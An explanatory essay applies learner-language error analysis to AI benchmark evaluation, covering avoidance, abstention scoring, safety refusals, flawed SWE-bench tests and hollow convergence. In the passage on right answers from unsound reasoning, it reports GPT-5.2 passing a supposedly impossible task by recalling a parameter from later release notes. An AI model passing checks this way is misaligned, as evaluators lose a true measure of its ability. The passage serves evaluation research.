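# Error analysis of AI failures: sorting errors by source, from language learners to language models

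## What error analysis is and where it came from

Error analysis is a method from applied linguistics, the study of how people learn and teach languages. Linguists developed it in the late 1960s and the 1970s. An analyst collects what a learner of a second language has said or written, identifies and describes each error, and tries to work out what caused it. From the pattern of errors, the analyst infers which rules the learner is following at that moment. Those rules may belong to neither the learner's first language nor the new one. People who test artificial intelligence systems now use a similar method. They collect a language model's wrong answers, sort them by kind and report the share of each kind.

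### Predicting errors from two grammars

Error analysis grew out of dissatisfaction with an earlier method, contrastive analysis. In the 1950s the prevailing theory treated a language as a set of habits and held that a learner's old habits interfere wherever the new language differs from the first. If so, a linguist should be able to predict the difficulties by comparing the two languages, without observing any learners. Robert Lado claimed in *Linguistics Across Cultures* (1957) that whatever resembles the native language will be simple for the learner and whatever differs will be difficult.

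Brown's textbook chapter *Contrastive Analysis, Interlanguage, and Error Analysis* divides contrastive analysis into four stages. The analyst describes both languages, selects items to compare, contrasts them, and predicts how hard each will be to learn. Linguists built scales of difficulty for the last stage. Clifford Prator's 1967 scale runs from level 0, where an item is the same in both languages and carries over, to level 5, where one item in the learner's language corresponds to two in the new one. An English speaker learning Spanish faces a level 5 problem with *ser* and *estar*, which both mean "to be".

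The scales were supposed to remove personal judgment from the prediction, but they didn't. Brown applies Prator's to Turkish speakers learning English consonants and can't settle on a level for *r*. The English sound is phonetically new to them, which suggests level 4. But Turkish has an *r* with a similar role in its sound system, and Turkish speakers can use it in English and be understood, which suggests level 3. English *r* may also be the hardest sound for learners from many backgrounds to pronounce, which could justify level 5.

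Corder (1967) reports in *The Significance of Learner's Errors* that teachers were not much impressed by the linguists' lists of difficulties. They already knew from experience where the difficulties lay, and linguists had not predicted many of the errors they saw in class.

In 1972, Randal Whitman and Kenneth Jackson used four contrastive analyses to predict how hard each of 40 items in an English grammar test would be for Japanese speakers, then gave the test to 2,500 Japanese learners. Brown writes that the results did not support the predictions. A 1970 spelling study by Oller and Ziahosseiny had already contradicted one prediction of contrastive analysis. It found that English spelling was harder for learners whose own language uses the Roman alphabet, such as French and Spanish speakers, than for Arabic and Japanese speakers, who had to learn a new script. Apparently, similar features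 can confuse a learner more than clearly different ones.

Contrastive analysis survived in a more limited role. In 1970 Ronald Wardhaugh distinguished between a strong version, which predicts errors, and a weak version, which explains them after they occur. Brown's example is the sentence "I am in New York since January". A prediction that a French speaker will say this could easily be wrong, but once one has said it, comparing the two languages' tense systems shows a likely origin. The weak version is much easier to defend, but that is partly a reason to be suspicious of it, because an explanation fitted to an error after the fact has not been tested the way Whitman and Jackson's predictions were.

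### Corder's argument

Pit Corder taught applied linguistics at the University of Edinburgh, and his 1967 paper is the usual starting point for error analysis. He found two attitudes to errors among writers on language teaching, neither of which involved much interest in what could be learned from them. Some writers thought a perfect teaching method would prevent all errors, so each one was a sign of bad technique. Others thought that errors would always occur in an imperfect world and that teachers should concentrate on dealing with them afterwards.

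When a two-year-old says "This mummy chair", researchers on child language treat the sentence as evidence of how far the child's grammar has developed, not as a fault. Corder proposed treating second-language learners in the same way. His working hypothesis was that at least some of their strategies are substantially the same as those of a child learning a first language. His central claim was that a learner uses "a definite system of language at every point in his development". This system is not yet that of the new language, but the errors it produces are systematic, so an analyst can reason backwards from them to the system.

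Correct sentences are less useful for this purpose because the speaker may have built them by rule or may be repeating something heard earlier, and an observer who doesn't know everything the speaker has heard can't rule out repetition. Corder gives the example of a recorded conversation about whether a boy called Billy had his egg cut up. The child answers "I showeds him", changes this to "I showed him" when the mother queries it, and then tries "I seed him". The mother supplies "saw", and the child adopts it. Corder counts three hypotheses that the child is testing, about subject-verb agreement in the past tense, the meanings of *show* and *see*, and the past tense of *see*. If the child had said "I saw him" at once, nobody could have told whether the child knew all three rules or was repeating a sentence heard earlier.

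Some wrong forms are chance slips rather than evidence of a system. Adults often make slips in their native language when they are tired, upset or lose track of what they were saying, and they can usually correct themselves once they notice. Learners must make such slips too. Corder therefore used *mistake* for a chance slip of performance and *error* for a systematic deviation that reflects what the learner has or has not yet learned. He wrote that mistakes have no significance for the process of language learning, and that the analyst should set them aside. *Failure* is a convenient neutral word for a wrong result that nobody has yet put in either class.

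Corder conceded that telling a learner's mistakes from a learner's errors is a problem "of some difficulty" and calls for a far more sophisticated study than errors usually receive. His 1967 paper founded the method on this distinction but gave no procedure for drawing it, so he could define it but not yet apply it with any confidence. Later tests for the distinction also have problems.

Corder also gave a new account of the errors that contrastive analysis had handled best, the ones that resemble the learner's first language. The older theory treated them as persistent habits from that language. Corder took them as signs that the learner is testing whether the new language works like the first. The errors occur where it doesn't. The two accounts disagree about what causes the errors, but both fit the same sentences, so a longer list of errors would not have decided between them.

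### Interlanguage

According to Frith's *Interlanguage Theory*, Larry Selinker introduced the term *interlanguage* for the learner's system in a paper he wrote in 1969, during a sabbatical at Edinburgh in which he worked closely with Corder, and published in 1972. *The Design and Implementation of a Framework* (Picot, 2023) quotes his definition of it as "a separate linguistic system based on the observable output" of someone attempting to produce the new language. The system is separate in that what the learner says matches neither what a native speaker would say nor an exact translation from the learner's first language. Even a complete description of those two languages would therefore leave out the learner's own rules.

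Selinker's evidence came from what he called fossilization. Some non-native features persist through years of teaching and exposure, while others seem to disappear but return when the speaker is anxious, unusually relaxed, or struggling with difficult material. These relapses follow a regular pattern, which Selinker took to show that a real system underlies the learner's language.

It is still reasonable to ask whether any linguistic system underlies learners' output. Tarone, in *Enduring questions from the Interlanguage Hypothesis*, holds that Selinker's idea is best understood as a set of questions, of which this is the most basic. Frith's 1976 study gives a sense of how far the evidence went. She recorded the spontaneous speech of high school students learning English on two occasions three months apart, and followed five points of grammar, including the past tense and the articles. Unlike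 most error analysts, she counted correct forms as well as incorrect ones. The results supported a rule-governed interlanguage for each student, with some movement towards standard English. They did not show each student reaching a new stage on all five points, as the simplest version of the theory would predict.

### The five steps, on one sentence

The usual steps in error analysis are to collect samples of learner language, identify the errors, describe them, explain them, and evaluate them. Corder's 1967 paper doesn't set out a procedure; the list comes from his later work, and Picot traces it to a 1974 text. An example discussed by Brown, in which a learner of English asks "Does John can sing?", shows what each step involves.

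*Collection* comes first. The analyst needs a body of speech or writing from the learner, and needs to know who the learner is, what their first language is, and whether the sentence came up in conversation, in an essay or in an exercise. The sample can still miss errors, since a learner who avoids questions with *can* will never make this error, however poorly they understand them.

*Identification* means deciding that something is wrong, and wrong compared with what. Here the sentence is plainly ungrammatical, and its meaning is easy to guess. The analyst reconstructs what the learner should have said, "Can John sing?", and defines the error by comparison with it. This reconstruction is called a *target hypothesis*, and it is still a hypothesis even when it looks obvious. Here the target is the same whether the learner meant to ask if John knows how to sing or if he is allowed to, but in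 another sentence two possible meanings could give two different errors. The analyst must also ask whether this is an error in Corder's sense or only a slip, which Corder calls a mistake. Brown thinks it is "most likely not a mistake", and a single sentence is too little evidence to say much more.

*Description* means stating how the learner's question differs from the correct one. Linguists call a label for what is wrong with the output a *surface category*, and the common ones are omission, addition, substitution and wrong order. "Addition" fits here because the learner's question has an extra *does*, but "wrong order" also fits because *can* comes after *John* instead of before it, so two careful analysts could classify the sentence differently. Brown's description also includes the relevant grammar rule, which is that English puts *do* at the front of a question with most verbs, but not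 with modal verbs such as *can*.

*Explanation* means finding the *source* of the error. According to Brown, the learner has probably reached a stage at which, in the learner's mind, every verb needs a *do* in front to form a question. "Does John sing?" is correct, and the learner has extended its pattern to a verb that doesn't allow it. An error that arises in this way, from inside the new language, is *intralingual*. Frith gives similar examples, such as "She must goes to school every day", which looks like a false analogy with "She goes to school every day".

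This account is plausible, but the error could also be *interlingual*, a case of *transfer* from the learner's first language. French can form a question by putting a fixed phrase, *est-ce que*, in front of an unchanged statement, as in *Est-ce que Jean peut chanter?* A French speaker who took *does* to be the English for *est-ce que* would also say "Does John can sing?" The analyst can't tell the source from the sentence alone and needs other evidence, such as whether learners whose languages have no such phrase make the error just as often.

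*Evaluation* means judging how much the error matters. Brown distinguishes global errors, which stop a listener from understanding, from local ones, which do not. The error in "Does John can sing?" is local because the listener still understands the question. Teachers are commonly advised that such an error usually needs no correction in the middle of a conversation. It might still be very interesting to a researcher, because how much an error reveals about the learner's rules is separate from how much harm it does. An analyst who ranks errors by one will often misjudge the other.

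The description and explanation steps rest on different kinds of evidence. Anyone can check the description against the sentence, but the explanation is an inference about what happened in the learner's head, and the sentence alone is not enough to establish it.

### From learners to language models

Picot writes that error analysis was most popular between 1967 and 1979. *L2 acquisition of grammatical morphemes*, a teaching unit from Lancaster University, places its fall from fashion in the 1980s, so the decline began at about the end of the 1970s. The main criticism was that studying only learners' errors leaves out everything they get right, and so misses much of the system the study was meant to find. Frith notes that Corder himself had made much the same point by 1971. Researchers began to study everything learners produce, and error analysis, once the main way to study second-language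 learning, became one tool among several. It has recently returned in work on large digital collections of learners' writing, in which annotators tag each error by type.

Evaluators of language models started with scores and later came to a similar procedure. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers, and the usual result is a single percentage. A developer can learn from the percentage how often the model failed, but little about what to fix. To learn that, somebody has to read the failures in the *transcript*, the written record of a model's answer and reasoning, or of all the steps it took. Reading transcripts became more necessary and more laborious with the arrival of the *agent*, a language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. An agent may make a mistake early in a run that doesn't become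 visible until much later. Since a large evaluation can produce more transcripts than any team can read, evaluators often use a *judge model*, a language model that grades or labels the transcripts of another. The result is typically a *failure taxonomy*, a fixed set of categories with a count for each.

Some of Corder's reasoning applies to models almost unchanged. A model may answer a benchmark question correctly because the question and its answer were in its training text, much as a learner may repeat a correct sentence they have heard, but on a much larger scale. Other parts apply less directly. A model has no mother tongue, and the closest equivalent as a source of errors is what it absorbed in training. It also doesn't get tired or upset, but many systems choose their words partly at random, so the same model can get the same question right on one attempt and wrong on the next. Evaluators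 therefore face a version of Corder's difficulty in telling an error from a mistake.

The larger difficulty, which "Does John can sing?" already raised, is that the procedure may find only surface patterns in failures and not their causes. Suppose an evaluator reports that a third of an agent's failures are "planning errors". This could mean only that the plan looks poor to a reader in a third of the failed runs, or it could mean that the poor plan made those runs fail and a better one would have saved them. A developer wants to know whether the second claim is true, because it indicates what to fix, but counting labels cannot establish it. Evaluators have an advantage over linguists here because they can often come close to replaying a model's conversation with one word changed, which is impossible with a learner, whose earlier state of knowledge cannot be restored.

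## Collecting failures and counting what the collection misses

An analyst collecting errors must decide whose output to read, on which tasks, and how much of it. These decisions can affect the result as much as the later labelling does, because an error that nobody in the sample had a chance to make won't appear in any category.

### Choosing the sample

In *Error Analysis*, McDowell (2020) collected one research manuscript from each of 18 Japanese materials scientists and counted 1,259 errors in about 57,000 words, or 22 per 1,000 words. The most common error was leaving out *the*, with 124 cases, followed by adding an unnecessary *the*, with 86. McDowell treats this ranking as a guide to the grammar help the writers need most. But one manuscript had 3 errors per 1,000 words and another had 57. Four of the 18 contain 44% of all the errors, so the ranking describes those four writers' English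 much better than the group's.

It also doesn't account for how often the writers needed each form. Most English sentences have a place for *the*, so even a writer who usually uses it correctly has many chances to make a mistake. A construction that came up only ten times in the manuscripts could be wrong every time and still miss McDowell's top ten, because the last entry there has 14 cases.

The type of task also affects which errors are collected. In spontaneous output, such as an essay or a conversation, learners choose their own words and can avoid whatever they find hard. In an elicited task, the researcher tries to make them use a particular form. Heidi Dulay and Marina Burt did this in the 1970s with the Bilingual Syntax Measure, a set of seven coloured pictures with questions. The experimenter points to two houses and asks "What are these?", and a child can hardly answer without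 a plural. But elicitation can also distort the results. In 1977 Porter gave the test to English-speaking children aged two to four. The order in which they seemed to master the forms was closer to the order for second-language learners than to the order previously reported for first-language learners, which suggested that the test itself was producing the order. Several studies of second-language learners that didn't use the pictures found a similar order, so the test probably doesn't fully explain it.

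Evaluators of language models face similar choices. Benchmark questions are elicited tasks. Transcripts of ordinary use are closer to spontaneous output, but users choose the tasks and may stop asking for things a model does badly.

Evaluators must also decide whether to label every failure or only a sample. A random sample is usually fine if they allow for the uncertainty. If 33 of 100 randomly chosen failures are "planning errors", the share among all the failures is probably between 24% and 42%, so a five-point difference between two models means very little. A sample that isn't random needs more care. If an evaluator labels 50 failures from each of two benchmarks, and the first produced 900 failures and the second 100, the second benchmark supplies half of the labels but only a tenth of the failures. The evaluator then has to weight the results by each benchmark's number of failures before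 giving an overall share.

### Schachter's relative clauses

In 1974 the linguist Jacquelyn Schachter showed in "An Error in Error Analysis" how badly error counts can mislead. She collected 50 English compositions from each of four groups of learners, whose first languages were Persian, Arabic, Chinese and Japanese. She then examined their restrictive relative clauses, which specify the person or thing the writer means, like *who speaks English* in "I saw the woman who speaks English". The Persian speakers made 43 errors in these clauses, the Arabic speakers 31, the Chinese speakers 9 and the Japanese speakers 5. From these counts alone, an analyst would conclude that the Chinese and Japanese speakers had mastered the clause and the others hadn't.

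Schachter also counted the correct clauses, and included a group of Americans for comparison.

| Group | Clauses attempted | Correct | Errors | Errors per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persian | 174 | 131 | 43 | 25% |
| Arabic | 154 | 123 | 31 | 20% |
| Chinese | 76 | 67 | 9 | 12% |
| Japanese | 63 | 58 | 5 | 8% |
| American | 173 | 173 | 0 | 0% |

The Chinese and Japanese speakers attempted 139 clauses between them, and the Persian and Arabic speakers 328.

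Persian speakers made nearly nine times as many errors as Japanese speakers, but only about three times as many per attempt. The groups rank in the same order either way. The differences in error rate between Persian and Arabic speakers, and between Chinese and Japanese speakers, are small enough to be chance. Together, Persian and Arabic speakers made errors in 23% of attempts, against 10% for Chinese and Japanese speakers. That gap is probably real, although clauses by the same writer aren't independent evidence. So the Chinese and Japanese speakers do seem to have been more accurate when they used the clause.

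Persian and Arabic put the relative clause after the noun, as English does. Chinese and Japanese put it before the noun, so the Japanese for "the woman who speaks English" has the order "English speaks woman". Schachter concluded that the Chinese and Japanese speakers found the English clause hard and therefore stayed away from it, so their few errors didn't show that they had mastered it. In *avoidance*, a learner makes few errors on a form because they seldom attempt it. Dividing errors by attempts doesn't correct for this, because learners who avoid a form tend to use it only where they feel sure of it. Counting correct clauses puts the groups in the opposite order, with 131 for the Persian speakers and 58 for the Japanese speakers, but it treats every clause a writer didn't produce as one the writer couldn't produce.

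The result also helped contrastive analysis, which had lost much of its standing by then. Its strong version had predicted the Japanese speakers' difficulty. The weak version starts from errors already made, so an analyst using only that version would have had little reason to look at these speakers, who made hardly any.

It is less certain that the learners were avoiding the clause. Kamimoto, Shimura and Kellerman (1992), in *A second language classic reconsidered*, argue that Schachter's data neither prove nor disprove it, and that she reported too little about her method for anyone to build on her figures safely. They say that to show avoidance, a researcher must examine the form, distribution and function of the clause in the first language, and establish whether the learners already know the English clause. Japanese writers might use few relative clauses in English because they use few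 in Japanese, not because they find them difficult, and learners who have never learned the English clause can't be avoiding it.

Kleinmann dealt with the last point in a 1977 study of other structures, including the passive. Kleinmann first checked that the learners, who spoke Arabic, Spanish or Portuguese, understood the structures, and still found that how much each group used them depended on its first language. The reasons for avoidance can vary. Dagut and Laufer found in 1985 that Hebrew speakers, whose language has no phrasal verbs, preferred *enter* to *come in* and *disappoint* to *let down*. Dutch has phrasal verbs, but Hulstijn and Marchena found in 1989 that Dutch learners were wary of English ones that closely resembled their own, apparently because they couldn't believe that another language would share such an odd expression.

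The most direct way to detect avoidance is to set a task that calls for the form every time. Bahar, Kunter and Kos (2026), in *Errors, avoidance, and L1 transfer in English relative clauses*, gave Sorani Kurdish speakers a translation test and a sentence-combining test, also analysed a set of essays, and identified avoided clauses as well as wrong ones. Kunter and a colleague also used translation with Persian speakers at three proficiency levels, in an analysis of 3,840 relative clauses. If the sentence to translate contains a relative clause and the learner's version doesn't, the analyst can record the avoidance, which a free composition wouldn't reveal.

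### Counting every occasion that requires a form

Schachter and Marianne Celce-Murcia, whom Ney (1982) quotes in *Error Analysis and Transformational Linguistics*, compared the study of errors alone to describing "a code of manners on the basis of the observed breaches". For many points of grammar, analysts can correct for this without a special test, because ordinary sentences create places where a form has to appear. Roger Brown, a psychologist who studied how children learn their first language (and not the author of the textbook discussed earlier), used such places in *A First Language* (1973). In this method, called *obligatory-occasion analysis*, the analyst finds every place where English requires a form and calculates the share in which the child supplied it. A child who says "two dog" has missed an occasion for the plural *-s*. Brown treated a form as acquired once the child supplied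 it on 90% of the occasions that required it.

Dividing the errors by the number of places that required the form would put McDowell's 124 missing cases of *the* in proportion. If the manuscripts had 3,000 places that required *the*, the writers missed about 4% of them. If a rarer form had 40 places and 14 errors, they missed 35%, which is arguably the more pressing problem even though it ranks far lower by number of errors.

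Scoring learners only on the places where a form is required doesn't catch overuse. In 1975 Wagner-Gough and Hatch described a five-year-old Iranian boy who used *-ing* almost everywhere, and said "I'm find it" when he meant "I found it". Suppose English requires *-ing* in 20 places and a child supplies it in all of them, but also in 30 places where it doesn't belong. The child scores 100%, but adding the 30 unnecessary uses to the denominator lowers the score to 20 out of 50, or 40%.

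Error analysis also misses the avoidance of relative clauses. A writer can almost always use two sentences instead, such as "I saw a woman. She speaks English." Some correct forms come from a wrong rule. A learner who writes "I wanted him to come" and later "I saw him to come" may have been putting an infinitive after every verb of this sort, but the first sentence still counts as a success. The method also measures learners against the grammar of English rather than their own rules, which linguists call the comparative fallacy.

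### Models that decline to answer

A language model can avoid wrong answers by declining to answer. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) point out in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that a model that always said "I don't know" would make no errors. OpenAI's web article about the paper, also titled *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. A model can get each question right, get it wrong or not attempt it (OpenAI, *Introducing SimpleQA*).

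| Model | Attempted | Right | Wrong | Wrong per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 99% | 24% | 75% | 76% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 48% | 22% | 26% | 54% |

The older model, o4-mini, gave nearly three times as many wrong answers, but only 1.4 times as many per attempt. As with Schachter's learners, counting errors per attempt narrows the gap but doesn't change the order. The two models gave almost equal numbers of right answers, so the newer one doesn't seem to have more knowledge, but it does seem to be better at choosing which questions to skip. If o4-mini had skipped half of the questions at random, it would have answered only about 12% of all the questions correctly. Evaluators have an advantage over Schachter because a benchmark has a fixed list of questions, so they can see which ones the model skipped.

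Most benchmarks score a wrong answer the same as no answer. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten popular benchmarks gave no credit for "I don't know", so guessing can only raise a model's score. They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above some threshold *t*. A right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns zero, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If a model has probability *p* of being right, its expected score for answering is *p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*), which is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*. With a threshold of 0.5, a wrong answer loses one point. Scored this way, the SimpleQA results would give o4-mini −51 and gpt-5-thinking-mini −4, although o4-mini has the higher accuracy. This only rescores existing answers, since nobody had told either model about a penalty.

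Declan Jackson and colleagues at the testing company Artificial Analysis built a benchmark around the same trade-off, *AA-Omniscience* (2025), with 6,000 questions on 42 topics. Its net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. The company's revised version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (October 2026), shows the trade-off in current models. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%, but a net score of 46, so it must have answered about 22% of the questions wrongly. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score, 54, and judging by its published figures, it got about 59% right and 5% wrong. Leaving partial answers aside, Claude was wrong in about 24% of its attempts and Gemini in about 7%. The revision also removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores even though the models were no worse.

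The company's "hallucination rate" instead divides wrong answers by all responses that weren't right, including those where the model declined to answer. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, a news article about earlier results, incorrectly describes it as wrong answers divided by total answers, and then gives Gemini 3 Pro an accuracy of 54% and a hallucination rate of 88%. A model can't be right on 54% of the questions and wrong on 88% of them. Under the company's definition, Gemini 3 Pro was wrong on about 40% of the questions. Claude Opus 4.5, with an accuracy of 43% and a hallucination rate of 58%, was wrong on about 33%. When they attempted an answer, both models were wrong about 43% of the time, despite the large difference in their hallucination rates.

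Before the revision, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest hallucination rate on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, at 1%. A model of that size presumably can't answer most of the questions, so it must have declined nearly all of those it didn't know. That is useful behaviour, but an error analyst would learn almost nothing about the model's knowledge from so few wrong answers.

### Refusals, unfinished runs and missing reasoning

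A safety refusal, unlike "I don't know", is not evidence that the model lacks the answer. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes how such refusals affected evaluations of Claude Fable 5 in 2026. Separate classifiers screened each prompt for topics such as cybersecurity and biology, and flagged prompts were either refused or sent to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. When the evaluation company Vals AI tested Fable 5 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, it scored 93.18% with Opus 4.8 filling in. Counting every refusal as a failure lowered the score to 55.56% and the rank from second to 94th. On Vals AI's overall index, the same change lowered the score by only a fifth of a point. Neither GPQA score measures how much science Fable 5 knows, because the higher one includes Opus 4.8's answers and the lower one reflects what a user would get without the substitute, refusals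 included.

Substitution also makes it harder to tell which model made an error. Artificial Analysis (2026) recorded it in about 8% of the tasks in its index, mostly science questions. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, noted the switch in a separate log entry, not in the answer, so anyone who read only the answers would have attributed Opus 4.8's errors to Fable 5.

For the next version, Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gives enough detail to check the effect. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, other models had helped with 23 of 267 tasks. Counting those as failures lowers the score from 85.02% to 79.03%. The difference is 16 tasks, so the other seven had failed even with help. Artificial Analysis lists 89 tasks in this benchmark, which suggests that the 267 are three runs of each. If so, an analyst who finds the same error in all three runs of a task should not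 report it as three separate findings.

LatchBio's *When it answers, Fable 5.1 is strong* reports that on several of its biology benchmarks, most refusals came after the model had begun its analysis. In the median case, it had run four commands and produced about 1,900 tokens (the short pieces of text that models read and write). These transcripts have no final answer to grade, but the steps before the refusal may contain errors.

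Runs also stop when they reach a length limit, which Vals AI set at 128,000 output tokens for Fable 5.1. Evaluators often count a truncated run as wrong, although the model may have been close to a right answer. Leaving these runs out isn't much better, because long runs tend to come from hard tasks, and the remaining failures would make the model's difficulties look simpler than they are. Evaluators can repeat some of the truncated runs with a higher limit to see how many succeed.

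Analysts can classify errors in reasoning only where the transcript contains some reasoning. Leaving out failures where the model gave a bare answer can skew the results, because these are probably not a random selection. A model may answer directly when a question looks easy or when it has memorised something similar. Suppose 300 of 1,000 failures have no visible reasoning, and 210 of the other 700 contain an arithmetic error. Arithmetic errors then occur in 30% of the failures with visible reasoning, but their share of all failures could be anything from 21% to 51%.

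### What to report about the sample

The analyst should name the exact model and say whether another model could answer in its place, where the tasks came from, how many times the model ran each one, and what limits applied. Then the analyst should account for every task, including those that produced nothing to label. For example:

*We ran 1,000 tasks once each. The model answered 820 of them, 600 correctly and 220 wrongly. It said it didn't know on 90, refused 50 and reached the length limit on 40. We labelled 100 of the 220 wrong answers, chosen at random.*

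This means that 22% of the tasks and 27% of the attempts ended in a wrong answer. If 33 of the 100 labels are "planning errors", then planning errors affect roughly 7% of all the tasks. The share of failures alone is a poor basis for comparing models. If planning errors make up 40% of one model's 100 failures and 20% of another's 500 failures on the same tasks, the second model makes them two and a half times as often.

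An exact-match grader can also mark valid answers wrong because they are missing from the answer key, as *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) notes. It therefore helps to report how many of the answers marked wrong someone checked by hand.

For learners, the equivalent is to report how many people took part, how many texts they wrote, what instructions they were given, how often they attempted each form, and how often the grammar required it. The analyst should also say whether anyone tested the learners' knowledge of the forms they rarely used, because without that information readers can't tell whether learners avoided a form they knew or didn't know it.

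## Deciding what counts as an error and whether it is systematic

An analyst defines each error against a target hypothesis, and choosing one is often harder than it looks. The analyst also has to work out whether the same failure would happen again. A failure that wouldn't is probably a mistake in Corder's sense, not an error.

### Overt and covert errors

"Does John can sing?" is an *overt* error, because anyone who knows English can see from the sentence alone that it is ungrammatical. In *Idiosyncratic Dialects and Error Analysis*, Corder (1971) contrasted such errors with *covert* ones, where the sentence looks correct but doesn't mean what the learner intended. For example, only the situation can show whether a learner who said "I want to know the English" (Corder, 1967) made an error. The sentence is correct if the learner hoped to meet English people, but the learner probably meant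 the English language, in which case *the* is an error.

An analyst who looks only for ungrammatical sentences will miss every error of this kind. To find them, the analyst must also check correct-looking sentences against their context, which takes much longer.

Corder described two ways to reconstruct what a learner should have said. If the learner is available, the analyst can ask what they meant, preferably in their first language, and put that into correct English. Corder called this an authoritative reconstruction. If the analyst has only old essays, they must infer the meaning from the context, which gives a plausible reconstruction. Asking is better, but learners can forget what they meant or accept whatever the analyst suggests.

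Evaluators can ask a model what it meant, but the reply is new text that may not describe how the model reached its earlier answer. With transcripts of ordinary use, it is often more useful to ask the user. If someone asked for "a short summary" and got 300 words, only they can say whether that was too long.

### How much correctors disagree

Annotators of learner corpora, which are digital collections of learners' writing, can write down their reconstructions so that others can check them. Anke Lüdeling, a linguist at Humboldt University in Berlin, argued that an error label makes sense only alongside an explicit reconstruction, called a target hypothesis. In Falko, a corpus of essays by learners of German that Lüdeling and colleagues built, annotators write two target hypotheses for a sentence. The first makes the fewest changes needed to make the sentence grammatical. The second also corrects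 meaning, word choice and style.

The number of errors an analyst counts depends on whether the target hypothesis is minimal or fuller. A Spanish speaker might write "She made me a question", following the Spanish expression. The sentence is grammatical, so a minimal target hypothesis leaves it unchanged and the analyst counts no error, but a fuller one changes it to "She asked me a question", which counts as an error.

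Christopher Bryant and Hwee Tou Ng measured how much people disagree when correcting grammar in *How Far are We from Fully Automatic High Quality Grammatical Error Correction?* (2015). Ten people each corrected the same 50 student essays. Bryant and Ng then scored each person as if they were a computer program, using the other correctors' versions as the answer key. Their measure, F0.5, reaches 100% when the corrections match the key exactly, and an unnecessary correction lowers the score more than a missed one. The human correctors did not score above 75%.

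Much of this disagreement is harmless, because most faulty sentences have several good corrections. But people who judge written work are also inconsistent for reasons unrelated to the work. *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026) cites a computing education study by Messer and colleagues in which 28 graders using the same rubric showed almost no agreement, and were inconsistent even when regrading work they had already graded. An analyst can easily check for this by correcting a few essays twice, some weeks apart, which rules out differences in taste between people.

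### When the reference answer is wrong

Evaluators of models rarely write target hypotheses, because benchmarks come with reference answers or with tests that serve the same purpose. But somebody had to write these answers and tests too, and could have made mistakes.

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks taken from real issues in open-source Python projects. A model is given the issue description and the existing code, and writes a change. It passes if the changed code passes tests that the model is not shown. In 2024, OpenAI selected the 500 tasks from 1,699 candidates, with three experts reviewing each candidate, to remove unfair tests.

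SWE-bench Verified still contained many flawed tasks. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks, or about 82. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required particular implementation details, so many working solutions failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for functions that the task description hadn't asked for.

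One task is to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears in the original programmer's fix but not in the task description. A model that solved the problem but gave the function another name failed. Another task comes from a change that fixed three bugs in a mathematics library. The description covers only one of the bugs, but the tests cover all three, so models often fixed the described bug and still failed.

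The audited tasks weren't a random sample, so the 59% figure can't be generalized to the whole benchmark. The 82 flawed tasks make up about 16% of the benchmark, and the share among the 362 unaudited tasks is unknown. For error analysis, though, the 59% may be more useful, because analysts read the tasks that a model keeps failing. Someone who labelled these failures without checking the tests might report that the model "misunderstands requirements", even though it had understood all the requirements it was given.

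OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, in its place, and later audited it too. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 tasks are broken, and the company withdrew its recommendation. Some of these flaws help the model, because tests that check too little let an incomplete fix pass. Human reviewers chose this as the main problem in 9.4% of the tasks. A mistranslated mathematics problem can also leave a reference answer that no longer fits the question.

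When many models fail a task in the same way, the reference answer is worth checking first. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), a benchmark of visual reasoning, 24 models produced 8,573 failed first attempts at 522 tasks. On tasks that five or more models failed, a median of 80% of those models failed for the same labelled cause. The paper treats this as a sign of systematic failure across models, which may well be right, but an ambiguous picture or a wrong reference answer would also make many models fail together. The labels will also tend to agree, whatever the models did, if each task mostly tests one thing, such as judging scale.

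### Right answers from unsound reasoning

A model can also pass for the wrong reason. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 of the SWE-bench Verified tasks that the company had identified as almost impossible. In one task, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only` that the task description doesn't include. The model's written reasoning shows that it recalled the parameter from the release notes of a later version of the software. The solution passes the tests, but it is a covert error if the benchmark is meant to measure whether a model can work out a fix.

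In *Silent Failures in Quantized LLM Reasoning*, Oladri, Varadaraju Priya and Wu (2026) tried to count right answers of this kind. They use the term *hollow convergence* for a correct answer whose written reasoning is incomplete, skips steps or can't be verified. They studied quantization, which saves memory by storing a model's internal numbers less precisely. They ran five small models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, on 2,000 questions at each of three levels of precision, and a judge model labelled the 30,000 outputs.

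Accuracy never fell by more than 3.1 percentage points. At full precision, the rate of hollow convergence ranged from 16% to 32% across models. The rate was close to zero on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems where the model has to write out the calculation. It was highest on multiple-choice questions in logic and science, which a model can often answer by guessing or from memory.

Reducing the precision made hollow convergence less common, although the paper's conclusion calls the change an increase. In the smallest model, Llama 3.2-3B, the rate fell from 32% to 19% at the lowest precision. In Llama 3.1-8B it fell from 30% to 14%, with nearly all of the drop at the middle level. Oladri and colleagues explain this by size and describe these as the two smallest models they tested, but two of the others have only 7 billion parameters. The paper lists both of those as unaffected, but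 the rate in one, Qwen2.5-7B, fell from 15.9% to 10.6%, which is too large a drop to be chance with 2,000 questions. These results make it hard to draw any conclusion about size.

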